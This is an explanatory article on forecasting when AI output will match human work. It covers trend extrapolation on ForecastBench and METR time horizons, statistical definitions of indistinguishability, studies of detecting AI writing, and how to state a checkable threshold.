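# Forecasting when AI output will match human work by extending capability trends

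## What it means to extend a capability trend

Extending a capability trend is a way to forecast when AI systems will do some kind of work as well as people. The forecaster collects test results from AI models released over several years, plots each result against the model's release date, fits a line through the points and extends it into the future. A horizontal line marks how well people do on the same test, and the forecast is the date when the two lines cross. Some forecasters plot results against training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, instead of release date. The research organisations Epoch AI and METR maintain many of the data series that these forecasts use.

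### A line, a level and a date

One example is ForecastBench, a test of forecasting ability run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Every two weeks, the institute gives AI models 500 yes-or-no questions about future events, and the models answer with probabilities. Once the outcome of a question is known, the institute squares the difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). It averages these squared differences over all questions, with an adjustment for difficulty, to get a Brier score. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Lower scores are better, so the trend line slopes down as models improve.

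*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) compares the forecasts of language models with those of superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate prediction. Lower scores are better. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, scored 0.131, GPT-4.5, from February 2025, scored 0.101, and superforecasters scored 0.081. The best models were improving by about 0.016 points a year. At that rate, the remaining gap of 0.020 would close 0.020 / 0.016 = 1.25 years after GPT-4.5's release, in May 2026. The paper projects November 2026 because its trend line doesn't start from GPT-4.5's score. A line that falls by 0.016 a year and reaches 0.081 in November 2026 passes through about 0.109 in February 2025, so GPT-4.5 was somewhat ahead of the trend. The May 2026 estimate wrongly assumes that later models will stay equally far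 ahead of it.

ForecastBench is a *benchmark*, which is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A *frontier model* is one that was among the best available when it came out, and a *frontier series* contains only the results of models that were the best at their release, in order of date. Developers also release small, cheap models, and including those would put the trend line below what the best AI can do. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts models on a common capability scale, also extends only the scores of models that were state of the art at release.

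A score reflects both a model and its *harness*, the software, tools and settings through which testers run it. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a blog post by Scott Alexander, describes the harnesses that forecasting companies build, which lead the model through a long research process with prompts, tools and advice about when to start helper agents. A later post, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, puts ordinary models about six months behind these specialised systems. A series that starts with bare models and ends with elaborate harnesses could therefore reach the human level about six months earlier without any change in the models themselves.

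*Extrapolation* means carrying a fitted pattern beyond the data that produced it. The *threshold* is the level on a measure that counts as matching human work, stated so that anyone can check whether a model has reached it. Here it is the superforecasters' 0.081. A careful forecaster also gives a *forecast distribution*, which spreads probability over possible dates, or over the possible values of a measure on a fixed date. Bastani and colleagues summarised theirs with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a forecaster recalls predicting METR's time horizon (the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time) for the end of 2026. The median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of a value below about 15 hours and a 20% chance of one above about 40. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in early February, almost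 eleven months before the forecast date, with an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours. The forecaster did not take that figure literally, since the test had few tasks that long, but still concluded that the forecast had been too low.

### Four assumptions

To get from two crossing lines to a claim about human work, a forecaster has to assume that:

- the measure tracks the work of interest;
- the past pattern continues until the crossing;
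- the human level is in the right place on the scale;
- reaching that level means what the forecaster says it means.

Any one of these four assumptions can fail while the other three hold. If a forecaster gives each an 80% chance of holding and treats them as independent, the chance that all four hold is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. An interval calculated from the scatter of points around the trend line leaves out uncertainty about the measure, the human level and the meaning of the result.

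AI has probably already matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, which shows how one assumption can hold when another may not. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* appeared in July 2026, four months before the central date and well inside the interval. If the leading system, from the company Cassi AI, and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. This does not prove that they are equally accurate, and the institute claims only that a match is likely. The past pattern continued well enough, but some of the early arrival may be due to a different harness. The models behind the original line worked from basic prompts without access to news, while Cassi's system searches for current information and combines forecasts from several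 models.

The measure is in more doubt. Half of the ForecastBench questions come from prediction platforms, and in one version of the test the models see the current market forecast for each of those. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 was largely copying it. Its answers correlated at 0.994 with the market's, and on 26 of 122 questions it gave the market's exact figure. A model can score well by copying an accurate price, without any skill at forecasting. The flaw also affected the slope. On these questions, models improved by 0.015 points a year when they saw the market forecasts and by 0.036 when they did not. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, a reply to the July announcement, complained that the institute had not checked whether the new leaders also rely on market prices. Good Judgment has a stake in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the evidence of copying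 comes from the institute itself.

Good Judgment also objects to the human level used in the comparison. The superforecasters gave their answers in July 2024, working largely alone and updating little, whereas they normally discuss and revise their forecasts. The institute concedes that its comparison relies on a statistical link to 2024 that becomes less reliable over time. Newer human forecasts would help, and the forecasting platform Metaculus collects them. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters still beat a team of the ten best bots, by 0.26 points per question on Metaculus's own scale. That margin is down from 20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and is far too small to distinguish from chance. Although four of the professionals beat every bot, the result lends some support to the institute's claim of a near match, at least for teams.

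The date when AI is projected to match humans depends on which humans it is compared with. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI systems would pass the platform's general community by April 2026 and its professionals by mid-2027. Both projections used the same AI trend, so the choice of comparison group moved the date by more than a year.

Even if all of that were settled in the machines' favour, ForecastBench would still contain only yes-or-no questions, and people who pay for forecasts often want to know what a decision would change. They need conditional forecasts, such as how likely a stock market crash is if a given party wins an election. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year before the post and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. There is a larger gap between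 what AI can do and what it is used for. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish the date when a capability first exists from the dates when firms deploy it and when it shows in the economy. So a computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right.

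### Where the method comes from

People extended technology trends long before AI models existed. The best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a steady pace. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, generalised it to the costs of 53 technologies. In their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a constant average amount plus a random disturbance, and disturbances in neighbouring years are correlated. They used the model to derive how large forecast errors should be at each distance into the future, and the errors in mock forecasts made from past data matched this prediction well. For AI, Kaplan and colleagues described neural scaling laws in 2020, under which a language model's prediction error falls by a constant fraction each time the training computation or data doubles.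 In 2025, Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the time horizon, which had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil argued from Moore's law that human-level AI would follow once ordinary computers matched the computing capacity of the brain. Sarma and colleagues point out that algorithms, data and training methods seem to have mattered in their own right. A forecaster could therefore have been right about the hardware trend and still wrong about AI, because reaching a given level of computing capacity does not guarantee human-level intelligence. Moore's law was also unusual in that Gordon Moore himself came to regard it as close to a self-fulfilling prophecy, since chip makers planned their work to keep pace with it.

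### The case for and against

In a review, Sarma and colleagues compare trend extrapolation with three other ways of forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Language models wrote most of the first draft, which the researchers then checked and revised, so the review is more useful as an overview of the field than as independent evidence.

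Surveys draw on what AI researchers know, but their answers depend heavily on the wording. The median date for the full automation of labour was 69 years later than the median for machines that outperform humans at every task. Prediction platforms react quickly and have a good record on short, precise questions, but their questions about AGI need a verifiable criterion, which tends to set a lower standard. Compute-centric models estimate how much computation human-level AI would need, often by analogy with the brain, and project when developers will have it, but estimates for the brain span orders of magnitude. Trend extrapolation starts from measured data, and forecasters can check separate trends against one another. But it cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau, and the link between test scores and general ability is unclear. Sarma and colleagues rate the growth of computing power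 as a robust signal and specific dates from any method as weak ones.

The best case for extending capability trends starts with how steady they have been. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tests a forecast from September 2024, a deliberately unfavourable date because developers were just introducing reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A forecast from the data up to that month would have been only slightly too low. The alternatives are poor. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 past predictions about AI in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from earlier predictions that had failed. People who decline to extend a trend are usually still extrapolating, because planning as if AI will stay as it is today assumes a slope of zero.

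The basic objection to extending a trend is that the trend doesn't show what caused it. Scores may have risen because of more computation, more money, better training methods or closer attention to the test. If the cause changes, the slope can change without any warning in the earlier data. Critics who start from this objection disagree about which way extrapolation errs. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* finds "severe deficiencies" in extrapolation used alone, arguing that it ties forecasters to what AI can already do and so leads them to expect too little. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits METR's data with curves that flatten soon unless another advance as large as reasoning models arrives. *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (Hobbs, 2026), a paper for the OECD, treats stalling, slowing, steady and accelerating progress as all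 plausible up to 2030.

A common objection to extending a trend is that every exponential eventually becomes a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts out exponential and then levels off. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* calls this an annoying talking point but grants that it is technically true. It is a weak argument about dates by itself, because the forecast fails only if the ceiling lies below the human level or the curve bends well before reaching that level, and the objection doesn't show that either is the case.

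### Which human level

There is no single date at which AI matches people, even within one narrow skill such as forecasting, because people's skill levels vary and models have already passed some of them. On ForecastBench, the median forecast of the general public ranked second in 2024, behind superforecasters. By October 2025 it had dropped to 22nd, with many AI models above it. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time on 5 September 2026, and other AIs came second and fifth.

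The same holds for ordinary office work. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) uses thousands of workers' ratings of AI output on text-based tasks from real jobs. It projects success rates of 88% to 97% on most of these tasks by 2030, if success means minimally sufficient quality. If success means matching the quality of an average worker, it projects nearly perfect success rates by 2035.

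## Defining "indistinguishable from human work"

On ForecastBench the threshold was fairly easy to state, because superforecasters had a score on the same scale as the models. Most human work has no such score. People often say instead that AI output will become "indistinguishable from human work", and the phrase can refer to at least four different thresholds:

- *Indistinguishability*: a stated judge, given a stated amount of output, cannot tell AI work from human work better than chance.
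- *Parity*: blind judges, who don't know the source of the work, rate the AI's as good as or better than the human's at least half the time. They may still be able to tell which is which.
- *Acceptance*: a client, editor or software maintainer who would normally take the work from a person takes it from an AI.
- *Lasting performance*: the work does its job as well as human work over months or years of use.

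### Work can meet one threshold and miss another

AI writing can match human work in readers' judgement and still be easy for software to tell apart from it. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes and three language models wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 award-winning authors. Writers and models got the same instructions, including 20 sample excerpts. When 516 college-educated readers compared the passages blind, they picked the AI's as better written 50% to 62% of the time, depending on the model. Yet the detection program Pangram identified 97% of the AI passages and never mislabelled a human one as AI.

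AI work that is slightly worse than human work can also be hard to identify. In *Comparing Large Language Model AI and Human-Generated Coaching Messages*, participants mistook half of the AI-written weight-loss messages for human-written ones but found the human-written messages a little more helpful on average. Whether the AI reached parity depends on ties, since the median rating was the same for both. If an AI's work wins 30% of comparisons, ties 25% and loses 45%, its win-or-tie rate of 55% meets the definition of parity, even though judges prefer the human work one and a half times as often as the AI's.

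Judges can accept a work without knowing whether a person or an AI wrote it. In 2026 the judges of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize honoured a story that some people suspect an AI wrote. According to Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026), the author insists that the story is his own work, and the Commonwealth Foundation stands by him. The magazine Granta asked the chatbot Claude about the text, and Claude's answer was that a human almost certainly hadn't written it unaided, but Granta's Sigrid Rausing conceded that the truth may never be known. We therefore can't currently tell whether a forecast that an AI-written story would win a literary prize by 2026 came true.

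Clients may also refuse work that would do well in a blind test. University of Michigan's *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* (2026) describes a study in which people judged AI-assisted writing as less authentic and less enjoyable even when the content was identical. Other clients will accept work they consider worse because it is much cheaper. Chakrabarty and colleagues estimate that the writers in their study would charge $25,000 for a novel-length manuscript. Adapting a model to one author and generating that much raw text cost a median of $81, before any human editing.

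Lasting performance takes the longest to check. A reader can judge within a minute whether a weight-loss coaching message seems helpful, but it takes months to see whether the message helps someone lose weight. The 21 raters in *Can ChatGPT write better scientific titles?* preferred AI-written titles for medical papers in 61.8% of 1,049 comparisons, but their preference doesn't show whether more researchers would find, read or cite a paper with such a title. If the threshold requires two years of equal performance, nobody can confirm that a system has met it until two years after the system comes out.

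### The best possible judge

Indistinguishability has an exact version. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a judge receives a text from a human source or an AI source. The human source produces any given text x with probability P_H(x), and the AI produces it with probability P_A(x). The *total variation distance* (TV) between the two sources is half the sum, over all possible texts, of the difference between these probabilities, ignoring its sign:

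TV = ½ Σ |P_H(x) − P_A(x)|

It is 0 when the two distributions are the same and 1 when no text could come from both.

The best possible judge knows both distributions and always names the source that is more likely to produce the text at hand. Because the coin toss gives each source a probability of ½, a text x adds ½ max{P_H(x), P_A(x)} to the judge's chance of being right. The larger of two numbers a and b equals ½(a + b + |a − b|), and each distribution sums to 1. Adding up over all texts therefore gives

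best accuracy = ½ + TV/2.

The best judge is right 55% of the time when the total variation distance (TV) is 0.1, and 95% of the time when it is 0.9. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, derives the same limit in terms of errors and stresses that it comes from the overlap between the sources, so even a more skilled judge can't beat it.

If TV were zero on every task, AI work would also be rated the same as human work and perform just as well over time, because the work itself would not differ. It could still fail on acceptance, but only because a client may care who made it. A TV of zero is therefore the most demanding of these thresholds. Nobody can verify it, because there are far too many possible texts to measure the two distributions directly. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) estimates TV for the GPT-2 family and finds that it fell as the models got larger, at every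 text length. Those models date from 2019, and the result is better evidence of a downward trend than of any particular date for matching human work.

There is also no single distribution of human writing to compare AI output with. Schnell points out that a mathematician proving a lemma and a schoolchild taking an exam are hardly samples from one source, and that a model's output changes with its version, prompt and later editing. Chakrabarty and colleagues showed how much such changes can matter when they fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o, one of their three models, on the complete works of each of 30 authors. Pangram then flagged only 3% of the AI passages.

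A test with real judges can only give a lower bound on TV. If a judge is right with probability a, TV must be at least 2a − 1, so 80% accuracy means a TV of 0.6 or more. Accuracy of 50% gives no information about TV, because the judge may have missed differences that another judge would see.

The formula also assumes that AI and human texts are equally common, which is rarely true outside a test. Schnell gives the example of a detector that catches 95% of AI essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If half of 10,000 essays come from AI, 95% of the flagged essays are AI-written. If only 1% do, the detector flags 95 AI essays and 495 human ones, so a flagged essay has a 16% chance of being AI-written. A good result in a balanced test is therefore weak evidence about who wrote a single prize-winning story.

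### More output makes detection easier

A judge who sees several texts from the same source can combine small clues. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) showed that, unless two sources are identical, the total variation distance between sets of texts drawn from them approaches 1 as the sets grow.

Suppose 55% of an AI's articles and 45% of human articles end on a hopeful note, and the articles are otherwise alike. The total variation distance (TV) is then 0.1, so the best judge is right about a single article 55% of the time. Given 25 articles from one source, the best judge counts the hopeful endings and answers "AI" if there are 13 or more, which is right 69% of the time. Accuracy rises to 84% with 101 articles and to 95% with 271, because the expected gap grows faster than the noise. In 100 articles, the judge expects 55 hopeful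 endings from the AI and 45 from a human, and chance typically shifts either count by about five. In 400 articles, the expected gap grows from 10 to 40, while the typical shift only doubles to ten.

The number of texts the judge needs grows with 1/TV². If the AI improves enough to halve TV to 0.05, the best judge needs about 1,080 articles for 95% accuracy, roughly four times as many as before.

This calculation treats the articles as independent. The paragraphs of a single text are not, and Schnell notes that although a longer text can never hurt the best judge, it doesn't have to bring the error down to zero. Ten extra paragraphs of standard legal wording would add length and almost no evidence. Still, "indistinguishable" has no definite date until the forecaster says how much output the judge sees. (The number of words that a judge needs can even serve as the measure itself, as it does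 in one method of forecasting from training compute.)

### Who judges

For lay readers of short pieces, AI passed the threshold some time ago. Porter and Machery (2024) tested ChatGPT-3.5, a model from 2022, on poetry. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *ChatGPT or Shakespeare?*, 1,634 participants each read ten poems, five by a famous poet and five by the chatbot in that poet's style. They did slightly worse than chance at telling them apart, and many preferred the chatbot's poems. The computer scientist Ernest Davis criticized the poems in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024). Non-experts in *Understanding how personality traits, experiences, and attitudes shape negative bias* also could not reliably tell AI images from human ones, and they preferred the AI images.

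More experienced judges can give the opposite result on the same texts. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paired 30 published non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words with 30 that GPT-4o wrote to the same titles. Four people who seldom or never used language models for writing identified 57% of the AI articles but also labeled 52% of the human ones as AI, so they were right only a little over half the time. They still rated their confidence at 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. Five people who often used such models for writing identified 93% of the AI articles and mislabeled 4% of the human ones, and their majority vote was right on all 60. The AI and human articles were therefore almost completely distinguishable, though not by the inexperienced judges.

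Across five such batches, the majority vote was wrong on only one of 300 articles, even though some of the AI articles had been rewritten to hide their origin. The judges were unusually good, because Russell and colleagues found one person who scored almost perfectly and then recruited four more with a similar background. Even so, one of them caught only 17% of the articles by OpenAI's o1-pro and none of those that o1-pro had written to sound human. The models also date from 2024, and a test with current ones could well come out differently, but it would show that AI had caught up only if it used judges like these.

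Judgements of quality depend on the reader too. The 28 creative writers in the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues also served as readers, though never of their own work. They preferred the prompted AI passages in just over a quarter of comparisons, while the general readers slightly favoured them. When the AI was fine-tuned on the author's books, the writers preferred its passages in 58% of quality comparisons and the general readers in 70%. So for expert readers of short passages, parity depended on whether the AI was allowed this extra training.

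However, the general readers barely agreed with one another about the quality of the prompted passages. Their agreement score was 0.08, compared with 0.41 among the writers, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means full agreement. When readers disagree this much, a win rate near 50% can result from many of them having strong but opposite preferences.

Such results also need careful conversion before they go into a trend line. Chakrabarty and colleagues report an odds ratio of 5.42 for general readers' quality judgements of the fine-tuned passages, which corresponds to the 70% win rate in the paper. Their ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. In a two-way choice, this equals the square of the ordinary odds, so the odds of choosing the AI passage are the square root of 5.42, or 2.33 to 1. Misreading 5.42 as the ordinary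 odds would give a win rate of 84%.

### Judges who can ask questions

A judge in a conversation can choose the next question, which should make detection easier. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had interrogators exchange messages with a person and an AI at the same time for five minutes, then say which was the person. They analysed 1,023 games with undergraduates and paid participants. Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when its instructions told it to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang, and 36% of the time without that persona. They picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time, which shows that they weren't just guessing.

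GPT-4.5 with its persona met the usual definition of indistinguishability, since the interrogators did no better than chance at finding the human. But someone who reversed every verdict would have been right 73% of the time, so the AI's messages differed from people's in some consistent way, which the interrogators took as a sign of humanity. They made small talk in 61% of games but were most accurate when they said something strange or tried known tricks for getting a model to ignore its instructions. An interrogator who knew this would probably have been harder to fool.

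The same experiment shows how a small test can make an AI seem more humanlike than it is. Without its persona, GPT-4.5 passed as human in 32 of 76 games (42%) with the paid participants, and Jones and Bergen found no statistically significant difference from 50%. But the 95% interval for that pass rate runs from about 31% to 53%, so the interrogators' true accuracy could have been as high as 69%. Among undergraduates, the same set-up passed in only 18 of 65 games, which is clearly below chance. Finding no significant difference in a small sample is therefore weak evidence that there is none. A threshold needs a margin, such as accuracy below 55%, and the test needs enough judgements to rule out anything higher. If judges are guessing, this takes about 800 independent judgements for an 80% chance that the whole 95% interval falls below 55%.

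### Length, human rivals and selection

The fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence ran one of the best-known tests with fiction. His test, reported in *The AI vs authors results! (part 2)* (Lawrence, 2025), used eight stories of about 350 words, four by ChatGPT and four by successful novelists, including Robin Hobb and Lawrence himself. About 3,000 people voted on the source of the first story, and 1,129 rated the last one. As a group, the voters were right on three stories, wrong on three and undecided on two. They gave the AI stories higher ratings on average, and their favourite was by ChatGPT. Even so, sizeable majorities agreed on the source of some stories, correctly judging Lawrence's own to be human work and wrongly judging Janny Wurts's to be AI.

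Some readers claim to do much better. A commenter on *How I tell human and AI flash fiction apart* reports a perfect score and says the AI stories read like a hack imitating good fiction. Someone guessing at random has a 1 in 256 chance of getting all eight stories right, so about four of 1,129 guessers would have a perfect score by luck. A few such reports therefore don't prove skill unless the readers can repeat their scores on new stories.

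Lawrence (2025) says he used very short fiction in the test because AI does best at it. He had recently read an AI-written book that was tolerable page by page but awful as a whole, because it repeated itself and lost track of the plot. That is one reader's opinion of one book, and models have improved since, but it fits the theory, because repetition and forgotten plot lines are clues that only a long text can contain.

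A quiz that the New York Times published in March 2026 compared a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, with well-known authors on five pairs of passages, again short ones. More than 86,000 people took part and preferred the AI's writing 54% of the time, according to a revised version of Chakrabarty and colleagues' paper. FlowingData's *AI or human writing passages* (2026) objects that such short passages don't require sustained coherence and expects that longer ones would still favour people. According to *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose*, Claude was given each human passage and wrote its own version, so a person had already decided what the passage was about. Claude had also chosen the human passages, not all of which were especially good, according to the blog post *AI or Humans?* (2026). The quiz is decent evidence that AI can match human writers at rewriting a paragraph, but it provides little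 evidence about writing one from scratch and even less about writing a chapter.

The choice of human rivals matters in all of these tests. Lawrence concedes that his authors write long series and seldom practise very short fiction, and *AIs can beat human fiction writers* argues that the human stories in his test were weak. In *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence*, the AI answers that readers rated above human ones were compared with informal text containing typos and unfinished sentences. Chakrabarty and colleagues used stronger writers, who had no time limit and received $75 for each passage, but these writers were imitating a famous author's style. Beating them is easier than beating the famous author, and perhaps easier than beating the same writers in their own voices.

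Selection can shift a result just as far. In *Some musings on AI creative writing* (Furret), a blogger objects that people choose the AI pieces for such tests, so readers see only output that a human has filtered. Suppose an AI's pieces win 30% of comparisons with human pieces, and quality follows a normal distribution with the same spread for both. If someone generates four pieces and submits the best, the win rate rises to about 59%. If the single-piece win rate is rising by ten points a year, it will take two more years to reach 50%, a mark the best-of-four rate has already passed. Chakrabarty and colleagues avoided this problem in their fine-tuning test by having each model write only one passage.

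Testers can also choose which system to test. Jones and Bergen tried seven models and five prompts in a pilot study and used the best performers in the main experiment. This is fair if the question is whether any AI can pass, but it exaggerates progress in a trend line unless the testers search just as hard for the best prompt for each older model.

### Writing a threshold that can be checked

A well-posed threshold states:

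- **The kind of threshold**: indistinguishability, parity, acceptance or lasting performance, with the period of use for the last of these.
- **The work**: its type, language and length, and the material that the AI and the human receive beforehand.
- **What counts as AI work**: the harness, any extra training, the number of attempts, who picks among them and how much a human may edit. In *Ability of AI detection tools and humans*, raters who had to tell human, AI-edited and AI-generated texts apart were right only 19% of the time, so nobody can sort this out afterwards by reading.
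- **The human rivals**: their experience, pay and time, and whether they work in their usual form.
- **The judges**: their experience with AI text, the number of pieces each one sees, whether they can ask questions and whether they know the source.
- **The passing score**: the measure, the margin, the treatment of ties and the number of judgements.
- **The deadline**: the date by which the system must exist, who runs the test, and what happens to the forecast if nobody does.

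"When will AI fiction be indistinguishable from human fiction?" leaves almost all of this open. A forecaster who answers "2022" and one who answers "2040" might not disagree about anything except what the question means. A version that someone could check would read:

*By 31 December 2028, will an AI system that is on sale to the public write short stories of 5,000 to 8,000 words that experienced judges cannot identify? The AI and writers with at least three stories in paying magazines work from the same one-paragraph briefs. The AI gets one attempt per brief, with no extra training and no human editing. Each judge uses language models for writing at least weekly and reads one story, which is equally likely to come from either source. The answer is yes if an independent, published test with at least 800 judges finds an accuracy whose 95% interval lies entirely below 55%, after allowing for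 judges who read the same story. If nobody runs such a test by the deadline, the question is void.*

To ask about parity instead, the forecaster would show each judge one human story and one AI story and ask which is better, with a rule for ties. The study by Russell and colleagues offers a rough starting point for indistinguishability. Its frequent users were individually right about 91% of the time, averaged over all five batches, but the articles were less than a fifth of the length the question requires.

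## Choosing a measure and building the series

Even with a well-defined threshold, a forecaster needs past results. If testers never gave the same blind test of short stories to the models of 2022 and 2024, there is no trend to extend. The forecaster needs a measure whose scale includes the human level and that also separates weak old models from strong new ones. Few measures do both well, so most forecasts use a compromise.

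### Four measures and what they are good for

The score on a single benchmark is the easiest measure to extend, and there is often a human score to compare it with, such as the superforecasters' on ForecastBench. It suits forecasts of a narrow skill over a year or two. Over longer periods the benchmark becomes *saturated*, meaning that the best models solve nearly all of it and a much better model would score hardly any higher. Benchmarks also fail to separate weak models, which all score close to zero. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* pointed out in May 2025 that nobody could forecast benchmark scores for the AIs of 2027, because benchmarks hard enough for them didn't exist yet. The same post recalls that by 2018 language models had beaten people on a reading-comprehension benchmark but were still useless for most tasks.

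A composite index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks, so harder tests can track progress after models score near the maximum on easier ones. This gives a long series that covers many skills. However, the index has no human level unless someone also estimates how people would score on it.

A time horizon is measured in human working time, so someone who has never seen the tests can still understand "four hours". The series also goes back to GPT-2 in 2019. But it only measures whether a model completes a task, not whether a client would prefer the model's work to a person's.

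Ratings of finished work are the closest measure of a threshold such as parity. OpenAI's GDPval is one source, and its internal successor uses projects from consulting, finance and design, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Expert judges are expensive and their standards can drift. Weak models also lose almost every comparison, so the useful part of the series is short. Still, ratings can correct an index. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two at the top of the ECI.

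Forecasters who care about parity will usually do best by taking the threshold from ratings of finished work and using a longer series to check how steady progress has been.

### From human working time to a time horizon

The method comes from Kwa and colleagues' *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure, which has four steps:

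1. **Time skilled people on each task.** METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to work as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If three people need 1, 2 and 4 hours, the task counts as 2 hours long.
2. **Run the model.** It attempts each task six times, with tools, and a program scores the result.
3. **Fit a logistic curve.** The curve gives the chance of success for each task length.
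4. **Read off the horizon.** The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 50%.

The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The left-hand side is the logit of p. A more capable model has a higher α, and β is the amount by which the logit falls each time the task gets twice as long. At p = 50% the logit is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). At p = 80% the logit is 1.39, so the 80% horizon is 2^((α − 1.39)/β).

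Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at each of five task lengths:

| Human time | 15 min | 30 min | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes out of 20 | 16 | 13 | 10 | 7 | 4 |

With t in hours, the best fit is α = 0 and β = 0.67. The 50% horizon is therefore 2⁰ = 1 hour, and the 80% horizon is 2^(−1.39/0.67) = 0.24 hours, or about 14 minutes.

The hour in a one-hour horizon is the time a person takes to do the task, not the time the model takes. METR finds that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete. The people METR timed came to each task without any background, like a new hire or a freelancer, so the hour doesn't represent an hour of an experienced employee's work.

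### Why the 80% horizon is so much shorter

In the example, halving the length of a task raises the chance of success only from 50% to 66%. Reaching 80% takes about two halvings, a factor of four. For real models, the gap between the 50% and 80% task lengths can be larger. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's results for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, a factor of 5.5.

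The gap is wide because length is only a rough guide to how hard a task is for an AI. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. It reaches 80% overall only when tasks are so short that there are few it always fails. Much of the failure at GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes therefore comes from particular tasks that it can't do at all, even with repeated attempts, rather than from a one-in-five chance of failing at each task.

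If β is the same for all models, the 50% and 80% horizons grow at the same rate, and the 80% horizon stays a fixed number of doublings behind. METR finds very similar trends for the two horizons, and Nguyen and Fithian found that a single shared slope predicted held-out results better than separate slopes on 11 of their 12 measures. The gap between the horizons, a factor of 5.5, is about 2.5 doublings. Models would therefore reach any given task length at 80% about seven months after reaching it at 50% if the doubling time is 89 days, or about 16 months after if it is 196 days.

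In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus says that even an 80% success rate is a lenient standard and asks for results at 95% or 99%. GPT-5's curve implies a 99% horizon of about half a minute, but METR doesn't publish such figures. Measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks would dominate the result. Anyone who needs 99% reliability must therefore extrapolate twice, along the curve to higher success rates and along the trend to later dates.

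### How far the human times can be trusted

Timing people is slow and expensive. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR typically collected about four attempts per task, and that for 29% of the tasks it had no usable times and relied on an expert's estimate. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the people METR timed are a very small and biased sample.

Errors in the human times affect the slope of the trend less than they affect the horizons themselves. If every human time is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor, and on a logarithmic scale the line moves up but keeps its slope. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with uncertain human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons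 by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, enough to shift a forecast date by three and a half months at the fastest published rate and by eight months at the slowest. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

An error that grows with task length would be worse, because it would change the slope of the trend line. ErnestScribbler could not rule out such an error, since METR may have used more skilled people for the harder tasks. Estimating human times instead of measuring them could also introduce one. In the task suite that METR adopted in January 2026, only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times. If the estimates for the other 26 were double the true times, the newest models could appear up to one doubling further ahead than they are, while the older models' results would hardly change.

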